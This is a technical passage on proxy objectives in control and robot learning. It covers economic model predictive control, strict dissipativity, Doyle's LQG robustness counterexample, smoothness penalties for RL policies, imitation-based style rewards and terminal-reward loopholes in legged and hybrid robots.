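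Other designers have relaxed these requirements but kept some of them. *FT-WBC* (2026) replaces a fixed pairing of the legs with softer rewards for foot placement and contact, but still rewards speed tracking and foot clearance. The humanoid in *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) must follow both a speed command and a stepping frequency.

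Designers still use speed commands partly because they are convenient. When a person steers the robot with a joystick, following those commands may also be close to the true objective. When the robot must reach a destination, designers increasingly handle the destination in a separate layer. In *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026), a navigation policy is rewarded for approaching a target position, but it moves the robot by sending speed commands to a leg policy trained to track them.

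A robot trained with random speed commands may also learn to spin on the spot instead of crossing obstacles, according to *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), which covers humanoid robots on obstacle courses. The paper's method instead picks a reachable patch of flat ground as the goal and calculates the speed and turning commands from the goal's position. The robot still tracks a speed, but following the command now takes it over the obstacle.

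According to *Spatiotemporal Agility* (2026), position commands have become a standard choice for four-legged robots built from separate modules. The paper reports that simple position tracking can make a robot sink towards the ground or respond poorly in some directions, and that it doesn't reward the robot for arriving at a particular time. For a robot that must intercept a moving object, the designers therefore added the time left before impact to the policy's inputs and combined rewards for timing with rewards for stable walking.

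## Can optimising the real cost make a controller unstable?

The true objective of a chemical plant is usually profit. An engineer who knows the prices can often calculate profit per hour from what flows in and out, so this objective is easier to write down than one for a good gait or safe driving. Most plant controllers still track setpoints, which are target values for quantities such as temperature, pressure and purity. This is partly because engineers can prove that a plant with a tracking controller will settle. A plant whose controller optimises profit directly may never settle, and some plants earn more when they don't.

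A plant is in a steady state when its state and its commands stay constant. A steady state is asymptotically stable if the plant stays near it after a small disturbance and eventually returns to it. An unstable plant may swing between safe limits indefinitely without running out of control.

### One layer for money, one for tracking

Plants usually divide the work between two layers. The upper one, real-time optimisation, finds the most profitable steady state. If $\ell(x,u)$ is the economic cost of one step and $f(x,u)$ is the next state, it solves

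$$(x_s, u_s) = \arg\min_{x,\,u}\ \ell(x,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x = f(x,u).$$

The lower layer is often MPC with a simpler, linear model. It minimises weighted squared deviations from $x_s$ and $u_s$, and its cost function does not include prices.

Good tracking itself saves money. Suppose a product must be at least 95% pure and each extra point of purity costs $1,000 a day. If the purity swings by two points either way, the setpoint has to be 97%. A better controller that limits the swing to half a point lets the plant run at 95.5%, which saves $1,500 a day. Rawlings (2011), in *Optimizing Process Economic Performance with Model Based Control*, put the benefit of linear MPC in ethylene production at $500 million to $800 million a year across 800 to 1,200 installations.

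But the division loses information. In the lecture slides *Economic Model Predictive Control*, Rawlings (2022) points out that the two layers use inconsistent models and that engineers may have to refit the linear model whenever the setpoint moves. The scheme also relies on the plant settling much faster than its economic conditions change. The upper layer usually recalculates only once the plant is steady, and Graciano, Jäschke and colleagues, in *Integrating Self-Optimizing Control and Real-Time Optimization using zone control MPC*, note that its updates are often too infrequent to capture every disturbance.

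### A temperature the plant cannot hold

Even a correct setpoint can lead the tracking layer to waste money on the way to it. Suppose a tank makes the best product at 100 °C, and the loss per minute at temperature $T$ is $(100 - T)^2$. Full heating can sustain only 90 °C. Let the command $u$ be the temperature that the current heating would sustain, so $u$ can't exceed 90, and suppose the tank moves halfway towards it each minute:

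$$T_+ = \tfrac12 (T + u).$$

The best steady state is 90 °C, with a loss of 100 a minute. The upper layer therefore passes down a setpoint of 90 °C, the closest temperature to the target that the tank can hold. Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008) designed an MPC controller that makes this kind of substitution itself. When it can't reach the target, it steers to the closest admissible steady state.

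Suppose a batch of hot feed raises the tank to 95 °C. A controller that minimises $(T - 90)^2$ cuts the heating to $u = 85$ and brings the tank back to 90 °C in one minute. This tracks the 90 °C target perfectly but raises the loss from 25 a minute to 100. A controller that keeps the unreachable 100 °C in its cost leaves the heating on full. The tank then cools slowly through 92.5 and 91.25 °C, and the total loss is about 92 units lower than with the first controller. If cold feed lowers the tank to 85 °C instead, both controllers use full heating.

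James Rawlings and colleagues developed this approach in *Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control* (2008) and reported the same asymmetry of fast and slow responses. They needed a new proof that the plant settles. The usual proof shows that the optimal remaining cost shrinks towards zero, but for the tank that cost is infinite, because holding 90 °C adds 100 a minute forever. The usual proof also fails with the cost of a three-minute plan, which rises from 158 at 95 °C to 300 at 90 °C. Their proof applies to linear systems and relies instead on the cost being convex.

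*Economic optimization in Model Predictive Control* (Amrit, 2008) shows a similar effect. In its example the next state is $0.3x + u$, and profit peaks at about $920 a step in a state that the system cannot hold. The best steady state earns about $866. A tracking controller moves quickly from the peak towards this steady state, while one that maximises profit can stay near the peak for longer. The shortfall from the maximum profit was $642.60 with tracking and $588.20 with the economic controller, a reduction of 8.5%. After a disturbance moved the best steady state, the shortfall was $102.59 with tracking and $48.72 with the economic controller. The percentage reduction in shortfall makes the economic controller look better than it is, because total profit changes by a much smaller percentage.

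### When standing still is not the best choice

Economic MPC generalises the idea to any cost function $\ell(x,u)$, convex or not. The controller optimises economic performance directly in real time instead of tracking a setpoint (Rawlings, Angeli and Bates, *Fundamentals of Economic Model Predictive Control*, 2012).

If the cost isn't convex, a controller that minimises it may never settle. Suppose the next state equals the command, $x_+ = u$, $x$ and $u$ must both lie between −1 and 1, and each step costs $xu$. In a steady state $x = u$, so each step costs $x^2$, and the best steady state is 0, with a cost of 0. But if the state starts at 1 and the controller alternates between commanding −1 and 1, every step costs −1, the lowest cost possible within these limits.

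An economic controller therefore leaves the best steady state to improve its objective. Starting from $x = 0.1$, a controller that plans a single step commands −1, then 1, then −1 again. A tracking controller would go to 0 and stay there. Engineers would call this behaviour stable, but it would earn nothing.

Engineers who want the plant to settle can add a regularisation term, $\tfrac{w}{2}(x^2 + u^2)$. Alternation between 1 and −1 then costs $w - 1$ per step, so it stops paying once $w$ exceeds 1. No other pattern does better, because

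$$xu + \tfrac{w}{2}(x^2 + u^2) = \tfrac12 (x + u)^2 + \tfrac{w-1}{2}(x^2 + u^2),$$

and for $w > 1$ the right-hand side is positive everywhere except at $x = u = 0$. The change is abrupt. With a weight of 0.9 the best behaviour is still to swing over the full range, and with 1.1 it is to stop.

### Strict dissipativity

To tell which plants will settle, theorists use a condition called strict dissipativity. It requires a storage function $\lambda(x)$, a non-negative number assigned to each state, such that every permitted step satisfies

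$$\lambda\big(f(x,u)\big) - \lambda(x) \;\le\; \ell(x,u) - \ell(x_s,u_s) - \alpha\big(\|(x - x_s,\, u - u_s)\|\big).$$

The function $\alpha$ is zero at the steady state and grows with distance from it. In words, a step can have a lower cost than the best steady state only if it reduces what is stored in the plant by more than the cost it saves. The plant can draw on its store for a while, but refilling it adds more cost than was saved.

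In the tank, the store is heat, and the function $\lambda(T) = 40T$ satisfies the condition. At 95 °C with full heating, the step's loss is 75 lower than at the steady state, but the tank cools by 2.5 °C and the store falls by 100. The tank can't repeat this reduction in loss without another batch of hot feed.

The alternating example has no such function. The step from 1 to −1 would require $\lambda(-1) - \lambda(1) \le -1$, and the step back would require $\lambda(1) - \lambda(-1) \le -1$. Adding these inequalities gives $0 \le -2$, which is false. The plant gains on both steps and returns to its starting state, so the gain can't come from using something up. With the regularisation term and $w > 1$, the condition holds even with $\lambda = 0$.

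When strict dissipativity holds, no permitted behaviour has a better long-run average cost than the best steady state. It also lets engineers recover the old stability proof, with a change of cost that Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller, in *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, a survey from 2018, call rotation:

$$\tilde\ell(x,u) = \ell(x,u) - \ell(x_s,u_s) + \lambda(x) - \lambda\big(f(x,u)\big).$$

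Over a whole plan, the storage terms cancel except at the start and the end. If every plan has to end at $x_s$, what remains is a constant, so the rotated cost selects the same commands as the economic one. But the rotated cost is zero at the steady state and positive everywhere else, just like a tracking cost. For the tank it works out as

$$\tilde\ell = (T - 90)^2 + 20\,(90 - u).$$

So the economic controller is equivalent to a tracking controller with an extra penalty of 20 for every degree of unused heating. The upper layer's setpoint was right, and the ordinary tracking cost was wrong only because it lacked this penalty. Few engineers would guess the penalty without starting from the economic cost.

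*Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (2019) explains that, if the plant is controllable enough, dissipativity is necessary as well as sufficient for steady operation to be optimal. Leaving aside technical conditions, *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) concludes that economic MPC settles if the best steady state is the best way to run the plant, and that if it does not settle, some unsteady way is better. This holds for the controller's cost and model, which may differ from the real ones.

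### How each plan should end

These results depend on how the controller treats the end of its plan. The simplest terminal condition makes every plan finish exactly at $x_s$. Write $V(x)$ for the cost of the best such plan from state $x$. After one step, the controller could keep the rest of its old plan and add a step of holding the steady state, so the new best plan can cost no more than that:

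$$V(x_+) \le V(x) - \ell(x,u) + \ell(x_s,u_s).$$

Averaging these inequalities over many steps shows that the long-run average cost is no higher than $\ell(x_s,u_s)$. The proof requires a lower bound on the cost but not dissipativity. An economic controller with this terminal condition therefore does at least as well on average as the best steady state, even when the system never settles.

The terminal condition doesn't force the plant to settle, although every plan ends at the steady state. In the alternating example, a three-step plan from $x = 1$ goes to −1, then to 1, then to 0. The controller applies only the first command, then makes a new plan from −1 that again returns to 0 only at the third step, so the state never reaches 0.

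Without a terminal condition, a short plan can cause the opposite problem and settle in the wrong place. Faulwasser and colleagues use the system $x_+ = 2x + u$, with $x$ between −2 and 2, $u$ between −3 and 3, and a cost of $u^2$. The state doubles at each step unless the controller counteracts it, and the best steady state is 0, which costs nothing. A one-step plan from $x = 2$ does the least that will keep the state within its limit. It commands −2, stays at 2 and pays 4 on every step forever. Longer plans do better:

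| Steps in the plan | State where the system settles | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |

In the long plans, the state approaches 0, stays near it and then drifts back up to 2 in the last few steps, because nothing after the end of the plan counts. Economists call this a turnpike, after the motorway a driver takes for most of a long journey and leaves near the destination. The longer the plan, the less this final drift affects the first command.

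A terminal condition can bring the system to its best steady state with a short plan. If a two-step plan must end at 0, the system settles at 0 instead of 1.33. But the condition can leave the controller with no feasible plan. From $x = 2$, a one-step plan would need a command of −4 to end at 0, which is outside the limits. The engineer also has to know the best steady state in advance, so the upper layer still has to calculate it.

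Faulwasser and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated chemical reactor that satisfies the condition. With a terminal condition, the reactor's long-run average production matched that of the best steady state. Without one, the reactor settled slightly off the optimum, and the gap shrank exponentially as they lengthened the plan from 5 to 30 steps.

### A reactor that produces more by cycling

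Chemical engineers have known since at least 1971 that some reactors produce more when they don't run steadily. In one standard example, a raw material turns into either a valuable product or waste, and the controller sets the heat flowing into the reactor. The criterion is the amount of product. At the best steady state, about 8.5% of the raw material becomes product, 83% becomes waste, and the rest passes through unreacted.

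Faulwasser and colleagues calculated the best repeating cycle, which lasts 11.4 time units and produces 0.0954 units of product on average, nearly 13% more than the 0.0846 from the best steady state. Judging from the equations, the cycle probably does better because it can let raw material build up while the reactor is cool, then heat it. The rate of the useful reaction rises with the square of the raw material's concentration, while the rate of the wasteful one rises only in proportion. The useful reaction also speeds up more with temperature.

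An economic controller can operate a process unsteadily when that is advantageous, without being programmed to cycle. Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings simulated one on this reactor from three starting states in *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC* (2011). The heat input jumped between its lowest and highest permitted values, and the reactor never settled, even though every plan the controller made had to end at the best steady state.

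The 13% gain is for the best cycle, which the researchers computed separately, so the controller may achieve less. The criterion also counts only product and omits the costs of heat, wear and handling an outflow whose composition keeps changing, so this "economic" cost is itself a proxy for profit.

Angeli and colleagues accept such cycling where a plant can store its product, since a tank downstream evens out the variation. In many other applications the plant has to settle, and they tested two ways of making it do so. The first is to add a penalty to the cost. A weight of 0.15 on the squared distance between the heat input and its steady value was enough, and so was a weight of 0.17 on squared changes in the heat input.

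The other method leaves the cost unchanged and sets a fixed limit on the total squared deviation from the steady state over the whole run. Once the controller reaches that limit, the reactor has to stay at the steady state. A higher limit lets the reactor stay near profitable oscillations for longer before it settles. Every method that brings the reactor to this steady state gives the same long-run average output of 0.0846, so the choice of method affects only the profit made before the reactor settles.

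Faulwasser and colleagues describe a method with a more gradual adjustment. At each step the controller also computes the best plan for an ordinary tracking cost, and the economic plan must reduce that tracking cost at a rate set by a number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. In their simulations, the same reactor settled quickly with $\sigma = 0.5$, and very slowly or not at all with $\sigma = 0.99$. The controller has to solve two optimisation problems at each step instead of one.

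### Buildings and a university energy plant

The best operation can also vary over time because prices vary. In a simulated building from the 2022 lecture slides, electricity prices and outdoor temperature repeat every 24 hours, and the best plan cools the building before the expensive hours. Rawlings compared a controller that tracked this daily plan with an economic controller that only had to rejoin it at the end of each plan it computed. Starting away from the daily plan, tracking cost 167.43 and economic control cost 161.51, a saving of 3.5%. Both controllers used the daily plan, which already provided much of the benefit of economic optimisation.

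The largest real installation in the slides is at Stanford University, which spent $485 million to replace a gas-fired power and heating plant with a system that recovers waste heat from 155 buildings. Since December 2015, software from Johnson Controls has made a new ten-day plan every 15 minutes from forecasts of weather, demand and electricity prices. The plant ran autonomously about 90% of the time, and operating costs were 10% to 15% lower than under the best team of trained operators.

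That is strong evidence for automatic economic optimisation, but it doesn't show an advantage over tracking MPC, which nobody tested there. The control scheme that Rawlings presents for such sites applies the economic cost closer to the equipment but still uses tracking. An economic optimisation at the top sets the production plan, further optimisations turn it into equipment and temperature setpoints, and conventional feedback loops track those setpoints.

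### Wear, trust and wrong models

Rawlings gives two reasons why practitioners prefer steady operation. Much of the equipment was not designed for strongly unsteady use, and operators may not accept a plant that keeps oscillating. An operator who sees a temperature rise and fall can't easily tell a profitable cycle from a fault.

Wear costs money, so one reply to the first objection is to include it in the economic cost. In the alternating example, the state equals the previous command, so $(u - x)^2$ is the square of the distance the controller moves a valve. If wear costs $s$ times this quantity, alternation costs $4s - 1$ per step. Once $s$ exceeds a quarter, the true cost is lower for steady operation, and no artificial penalty is needed. But engineers rarely know the price of a valve movement that precisely, and if they raise $s$ until the operators stop complaining, they are tuning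 a proxy again.

A limit on how far the plant can move from rest may reassure operators more easily. In one approach, which Faulwasser and colleagues call Lyapunov-based, the engineer starts with a conventional controller known to stabilise the plant and a function that measures how far the plant is from rest. The economic controller is unrestricted within a region where this function is small. If the plant leaves the region, the controller has to bring it back at least as fast as the conventional controller would. The plant can oscillate, but only within bounds the engineer has chosen. The restriction can reduce profit considerably, and the function may be hard to find for a complicated plant.

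Model error is the most serious objection. The stability and performance guarantees in the survey assume a perfect model and no disturbances. A tracking controller can try to cancel every disturbance, but an economic controller should exploit favourable ones, such as the hot feed in the tank. Faulwasser and colleagues warn that methods for making tracking MPC robust may therefore perform poorly with an economic cost. Designers can instead tune the cost to compensate for the model's errors, as Gros and Zanon do, but the tuned cost is no longer the plant's actual economic cost.

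Some designers keep two layers but make the upper one dynamic. In the arrangement Eskandari (2017) describes, the upper layer computes a whole economic trajectory instead of a steady state, and MPC tracks it. The plant can then follow a profitable cycle and keep a separate tracking controller, but that controller receives no price information between updates. The survey also describes a tracking cost designed to approximate the economic cost near the steady state, much as the rotated cost did for the tank.

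In 2018, Faulwasser and colleagues wrote that economic MPC had not yet had the industrial impact of ordinary MPC. Four years later, Rawlings wrote that it was still an open question which plants, costs and disturbances make the difference in performance large. *Economic data-enabled predictive control using machine learning* (2025) describes tracking MPC as widely adopted for the lower layer. Many plants can't measure all their important states in real time, which is a practical obstacle to replacing tracking MPC. The paper addresses this with a method that learns from recorded inputs and outputs, and needs neither a model built from physical laws nor a full measurement of the state.

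Recent work also extends the theory to problems with more than one best steady state. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) considers costs that depend only on the command. For instance, if the cost counts only motor force, a cart can rest at any position at no cost. The paper proves that the controller brings the system to the set of best steady states if a version of strict dissipativity holds for the whole set. The engineer does not have to choose one of these states as a target.

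## What goes wrong when a secondary criterion is left out?

The cycling reactor's main criterion was sensible, since its owners wanted more product, but its cost function left out wear on the equipment. Designers tend to forget requirements like limiting wear because a human operator would take them for granted. For example, a machine should keep working if a motor is slightly stronger than specified, it shouldn't shake itself to pieces, and it should finish a job if it can.

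### A motor one per cent too strong

Engineers measure robustness by how wrong the model can be before feedback makes the machine unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the motor's real strength can differ from its assumed strength. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where its amplification falls to one.

An LQR controller that measures every state stays stable if the motor is half as strong as assumed or many times stronger, or if the loop lags by up to 60°, a sixth of a cycle. Designers get these margins even though no term in the LQR cost represents them.

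Most machines can't measure every state, so engineers usually estimate the states with a Kalman filter, which gives the best possible estimate when the noise is random and the model is correct. Feeding that estimate to the LQR law gives the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which achieves the lowest expected cost of any controller with the same measurements. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins, because adding the filter removes the ones that LQR provides.

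His counterexample has two states and one sensor:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m\,u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v .$$

The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$ and the sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1. The motor's real strength is $m$, and the designer believes it is 1. The cost is the average of $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal feedback gain on each estimated state is $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$, and the filter corrects both estimates with a gain of $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$. For the loop to be stable, the motor strength must satisfy

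$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df} .$$

If $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 60, both gains are 10, and the machine becomes unstable once the motor is 1% stronger than assumed. The other stability conditions require $m$ to be above about 0.93. With measurements of both states, the same feedback law would be stable for any $m$ above 0.2. Raising $q$ and $\sigma$ to about 10,000 reduces the tolerance for a stronger motor to one part in ten thousand.

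The LQG cost averages over random noise but assumes the model is exact, so a controller can be optimal and still have almost no margin for model error. The filter contributes to this because it corrects its estimates as if every unexpected measurement came from the disturbance. The disturbance pushes both states equally, whereas an error in the motor strength directly affects only the second. In Doyle's example, lowering the penalty on commands or assuming a larger disturbance makes the controller more fragile, though he noted that designers had thought of both as ways to make a controller less sensitive. He advised LQG designers to test the margins of each design.

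Control theorists then began to build robustness into the design. In loop transfer recovery, the engineer designs the filter as if extra noise entered alongside the command. This gives up some accuracy in the estimate to regain stability margin. H-infinity control replaces the average cost with the worst amplification of any disturbance, and an engineer can represent model error as one of the disturbances. A related method, μ analysis, calculates how large a specified combination of model errors can grow before the loop becomes unstable.

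RL can reproduce the same weakness. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) searched for a policy on a discrete-time version of Doyle's example, using the LQG cost as the reward. The optimal LQG controller was stable for motor strengths between 0.980 and 1.0007. The policy they found had an LQG cost about 8% higher and was hardly more robust, with stability between 0.963 and 1.011.

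Adding more random disturbance in training would have made this worse, because the optimal margins shrink as the disturbance grows. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied each command by a random factor, up to 40% above or below 1. As they increased the variation, the margins widened, but the cost rose. They tried this on only two small systems and offered no proof, but Song and colleagues applied the same idea to a much harder machine when they varied a drone's thrust in training. Another option is to measure the margin and treat it as a second objective. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes an experiment for estimating, without a model, the longest measurement delay a controller can tolerate.

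### Why learned policies switch abruptly

A policy trained by RL often jumps between its largest and smallest commands many times a second, a behavior engineers call bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) traces this partly to rewards that include no penalty on the command.

Suppose the command $a$ must lie between −1 and 1 and affects the motion in proportion to its size, as a force does. Let $\beta$ be the future reward gained per unit of command at this instant. The best command then maximises $\beta a$ minus whatever the command costs:

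| Cost of the command | Best command, $\beta = 0.1$ | Best command, $\beta = -0.1$ | Best command, $\beta = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Absolute size of $a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a^2$ | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.75 |

Without a penalty on the command, a tiny change in the state can reverse the sign of $\beta$ and switch the command from one limit to the other, whereas the same change barely affects the command when its square is penalized.

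Seyde and colleagues tested policies restricted to the two extreme commands. On most of their simulated benchmark tasks, these policies did about as well as ordinary ones, which often chose extreme commands anyway. The simulated motors never wore out, so the reward gave no reason to avoid switching between extremes. According to *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), such switching may be optimal in the simulator, but on a real aircraft it causes high currents that wear out the actuators.

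The missing cost only partly explains why learned controllers oscillate. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-dimensional task with no noise, in which the command is added to the position. The ideal command equals the remaining distance to the goal, so the best policy is smooth. The RL programs still learned something close to binary switching and oscillated around the goal. The researchers suspect that a policy that learns to oscillate early in training has trouble learning to stop.

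Their remedy, called CAPS, acts on the policy directly and leaves the reward alone. If $J$ is the usual measure of the policy's performance, training maximises

$$J - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\| ,$$

where $\bar s_t$ is a slightly perturbed copy of the state $s_t$. The first penalty discourages changes of command from one step to the next, and the second discourages different commands in nearly identical states.

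Mysore and colleagues tried this on a real quadrotor that had to follow a pilot's commanded rotation rates. They compared their controller with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with a heavily engineered reward, and with a conventional PID controller, which responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

| Controller | Mean tracking error | Mean current |
|---|---|---|
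| PID | 5.01°/s | 8.07 A |
| Neuroflight | 5.19°/s | 22.87 A |
| First penalty only | 7.82°/s | 7.59 A |
| Second penalty only | 14.85°/s | 4.59 A |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28°/s | 4.86 A |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% larger. The researchers considered an error below 10°/s acceptable for flight. They also gave the CAPS policies a simpler reward, so the smoothness penalties may not explain the whole reduction in current. CAPS also drew about 40% less current than the PID controller, again with worse tracking.

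Filtering the motor commands looks like an easier fix, but it can make control worse because a policy trained without a filter was not trained to compensate for the delay the filter adds. In the one-dimensional task, one of the filters tested caused a complete loss of control.

Legged robots are still usually trained with a reward that penalises abrupt commands. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) notes that designers have to tune these penalties by hand, and that the policy has to discover smooth behaviour by random exploration.

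In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) simplify CAPS by keeping only the penalty on changes in commands over time. They square this penalty and increase its weight steadily from zero during training. They prove that it also limits how much commands can differ between two states that lead to the same next state, because both commands must be close to the command in that next state. Nearby states often share possible next states, so the penalty also makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise.

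Across ten simulated test cases, the smoothing method reduced a score for high-frequency content in the commands by 63% on average. Increasing the smoothness penalty gradually mattered most on a simulated four-legged robot trained with the SAC algorithm. The average reward was 3,656 without smoothing, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 with the gradual increase. The gradual increase produced less smooth commands than the full penalty did, but they were still far smoother than with no penalty.

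The first task on a real Franka arm was to hold the gripper within 10 cm of a target for one second. The unsmoothed policy succeeded on 8% of 36 targets, CAPS on 50% and the new method on 72%, although all three had succeeded every time in simulation. The second task was to place a cube, and they succeeded four, six and five times respectively, but ten trials each were too few to rank them. Ahn and colleagues had left out the usual reward penalties and the random variation of the simulator, so the unsmoothed policy was easier to beat than a normal industrial baseline would be.

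### Running like a German Shepherd

Speed rewards have a similar gap. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, rewarded simulated bodies mainly for moving forward, with a small penalty on torque. Their humanoid had 21 powered joints, which gave it many ways to move forward. It tended to settle on what they called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits", and the gait varied a lot between training runs.

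This reward succeeded by its own criterion. The bodies learned to jump hurdles, crouch under platforms and steer round walls because the terrain required these skills, even though none was specifically rewarded. Some of the humanoid's gaits also looked good. A simulated walker trained on hurdles coped better with changes such as altered friction than one trained on flat ground. Varied terrain can therefore replace some reward terms, but it does not discourage a gait that works but looks strange.

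On a real robot, a strange gait may not work at all. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated Unitree A1 only to match commanded speeds. It moved by vibrating its legs so violently that they did not risk testing it on hardware. The usual fix was to add 13 style terms to the reward, most of them to suppress unwanted behaviour. The researchers replaced all 13 with one term learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd.

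The term comes from a second neural network, the discriminator, which looks at short movements and learns to output 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot. If its output is $D$, the robot's style reward is

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big).$$

A movement that passes for the dog's gets a reward of 1, a doubtful one with $D = 0$ gets 0.75, and one that is clearly not the dog's gets 0. The robot doesn't have to reproduce any particular recording, so it can still turn or change speed as commanded. It followed the commanded speeds with a lower cost of transport (counting only positive mechanical power) in simulation than the policy with 13 style terms, and it changed gait as it sped up. Fu and colleagues got gait changes from an energy penalty without any animal data, so imitation is one of several ways to supply the missing criterion.

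The style term also needs a weight. Escontrela and colleagues gave it 0.65 and the task 0.35, whereas *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives it 0.1 and the rest of the reward 0.9. The right weight may depend on the movement. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that imitation helps with regular, stable gaits, but that designers should weaken or remove it for highly dynamic movements.

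### Waiting beside the goal

A reward can also go wrong because of when it stops. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled balancing robot with tilting propellers that help it climb steps. The robot earned a small reward at every time step for staying upright and using its propellers sensibly. Reaching the goal earned a bonus of 1,000 but ended the episode, so the smaller rewards stopped too.

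An episode lasts up to 600 steps, and the robot could collect about 9 points per step without making progress. Suppose it earns those 9 points wherever it is, and ignore discounting. The correction that Li and colleagues use adds 9 points to the bonus for every step left in the episode:

| Behaviour | Total without correction | Total with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal at step 150 | 1,350 + 1,000 = 2,350 | 2,350 + 4,050 = 6,400 |
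| Wait nearby, reach it at step 590 | 5,310 + 1,000 = 6,310 | 6,310 + 90 = 6,400 |
| Never reach it | 5,400 | 5,400 |

Without the correction, the robot gets the most reward by waiting beside the goal until the last moment, and it gets more by never arriving than by arriving promptly. The correction makes arriving always worth 1,000 more than not arriving. In general, the goal reward is $G + \lambda(T - t)$, where $G$ is the bonus, $T$ the length of the episode and $t$ the arrival time. If $\lambda$ equals the reward per step, the total reward no longer depends on $t$, so this term alone gives the robot no reason to hurry. Li and colleagues also penalise stalling near the target.

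Whether the robot gains by waiting depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per step, 9 points on every future step are worth at most 900 now, less than the bonus, so the robot should finish even without the correction. With 0.999, the 450 remaining steps are worth about 3,260, and the robot gains more by waiting. Rudin and colleagues' robot stalled for a different reason: discounting reduced the weight of penalties for later effort. Li and colleagues call their correction approximate and report no training run without it.

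The opposite mistake is to give each step a penalty larger than its reward. If each step scores −1 and a crash scores −30, a robot with 600 steps left and little chance of reaching the goal gets a higher score by crashing immediately. Fu and colleagues gave a bonus for every step without a fall, which guards against this.

The designer also has to define what counts as reaching the goal. The propeller robot gets its bonus only if it is close to the goal horizontally and vertically, nearly upright and not rotating fast. When Li and colleagues rescored the same trajectories by horizontal distance alone, the apparent success rate rose by a factor of up to 6.3. In many of the additional trajectories counted as successes, the robot had fallen over or was still tumbling.

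### A penalty or a limit?

Once designers notice an omission, they can add a penalty to the reward or impose a constraint. Suppose a walking robot can gain 50 points on flat ground, or 200 on stairs, by exceeding its torque limit on ten time steps of an episode. A penalty of 6 points per violation is enough to stop this on flat ground, but stopping it on stairs as well takes a larger penalty, such as 21 points. With that larger penalty, a robot early in training may exceed the limit on 500 time steps and lose 10,500 points, far more than it could earn by learning to walk.

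With a constraint, the designer sets the limit directly, in newton metres, and the training program enforces it. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) describes controllers trained this way for several legged robots with different bodies, with only one reward coefficient to tune. Kordos and colleagues' robot broke its limits less often with constraints (0.5%) than with a conventional reward (13.3%), although the two rewards also differed in other ways.

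Constraints can also be too strict. *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", uses the same scheme as Kordos and colleagues' controller, in which a violation gives the episode some probability of ending. The penalty therefore grows with the reward the robot can still expect to earn. If the probability is 25%, a violation reduces an expected future reward of 100 points by 25, and one of 400 points by 100. The scheme depends on this expected reward being positive, since otherwise the robot would benefit from ending the episode early. When the researchers enforced the constraints too harshly, learning failed completely because the robot could no longer explore. Style constraints that suited flat ground also hindered the robot on difficult terrain.

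A limit suits a requirement with a natural threshold, such as a motor's maximum torque. Looking natural is harder to express as a limit. For energy, less is always better, so someone still has to pick the budget, and Huang and colleagues had to try five different budgets.

Critics of both repairs object that every added term is one more proxy, with its own weight or threshold to tune and its own side effects. For example, the posture and propeller terms that designers added to help the propeller robot climb also gave it an incentive to wait beside the goal. Raising the weight of its energy penalty from 0 to 4 cut the energy for a one-step climb from 740 to 658 J, but it also cut the share of episodes in which the robot climbed at least one step from 53% to 40%. At a weight of 8, the energy fell to 505 J and the share to 12%. *PALo* (2025) warns that overly complex rewards can themselves cause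 unnatural movement, because the policy finds loopholes in them.

Some designers have responded by cutting terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but that fewer than 10 are enough for robust walking on rough ground and make tuning much quicker. Others use one learned term in place of many. According to *T-GMP* (2026), a style reward learned from motion data makes the policy much less sensitive to the other weights, so designers can reuse one set with little adjustment. Its reward still includes terms for smooth motion and energy use.

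## When does optimising a proxy harder make the real result worse?

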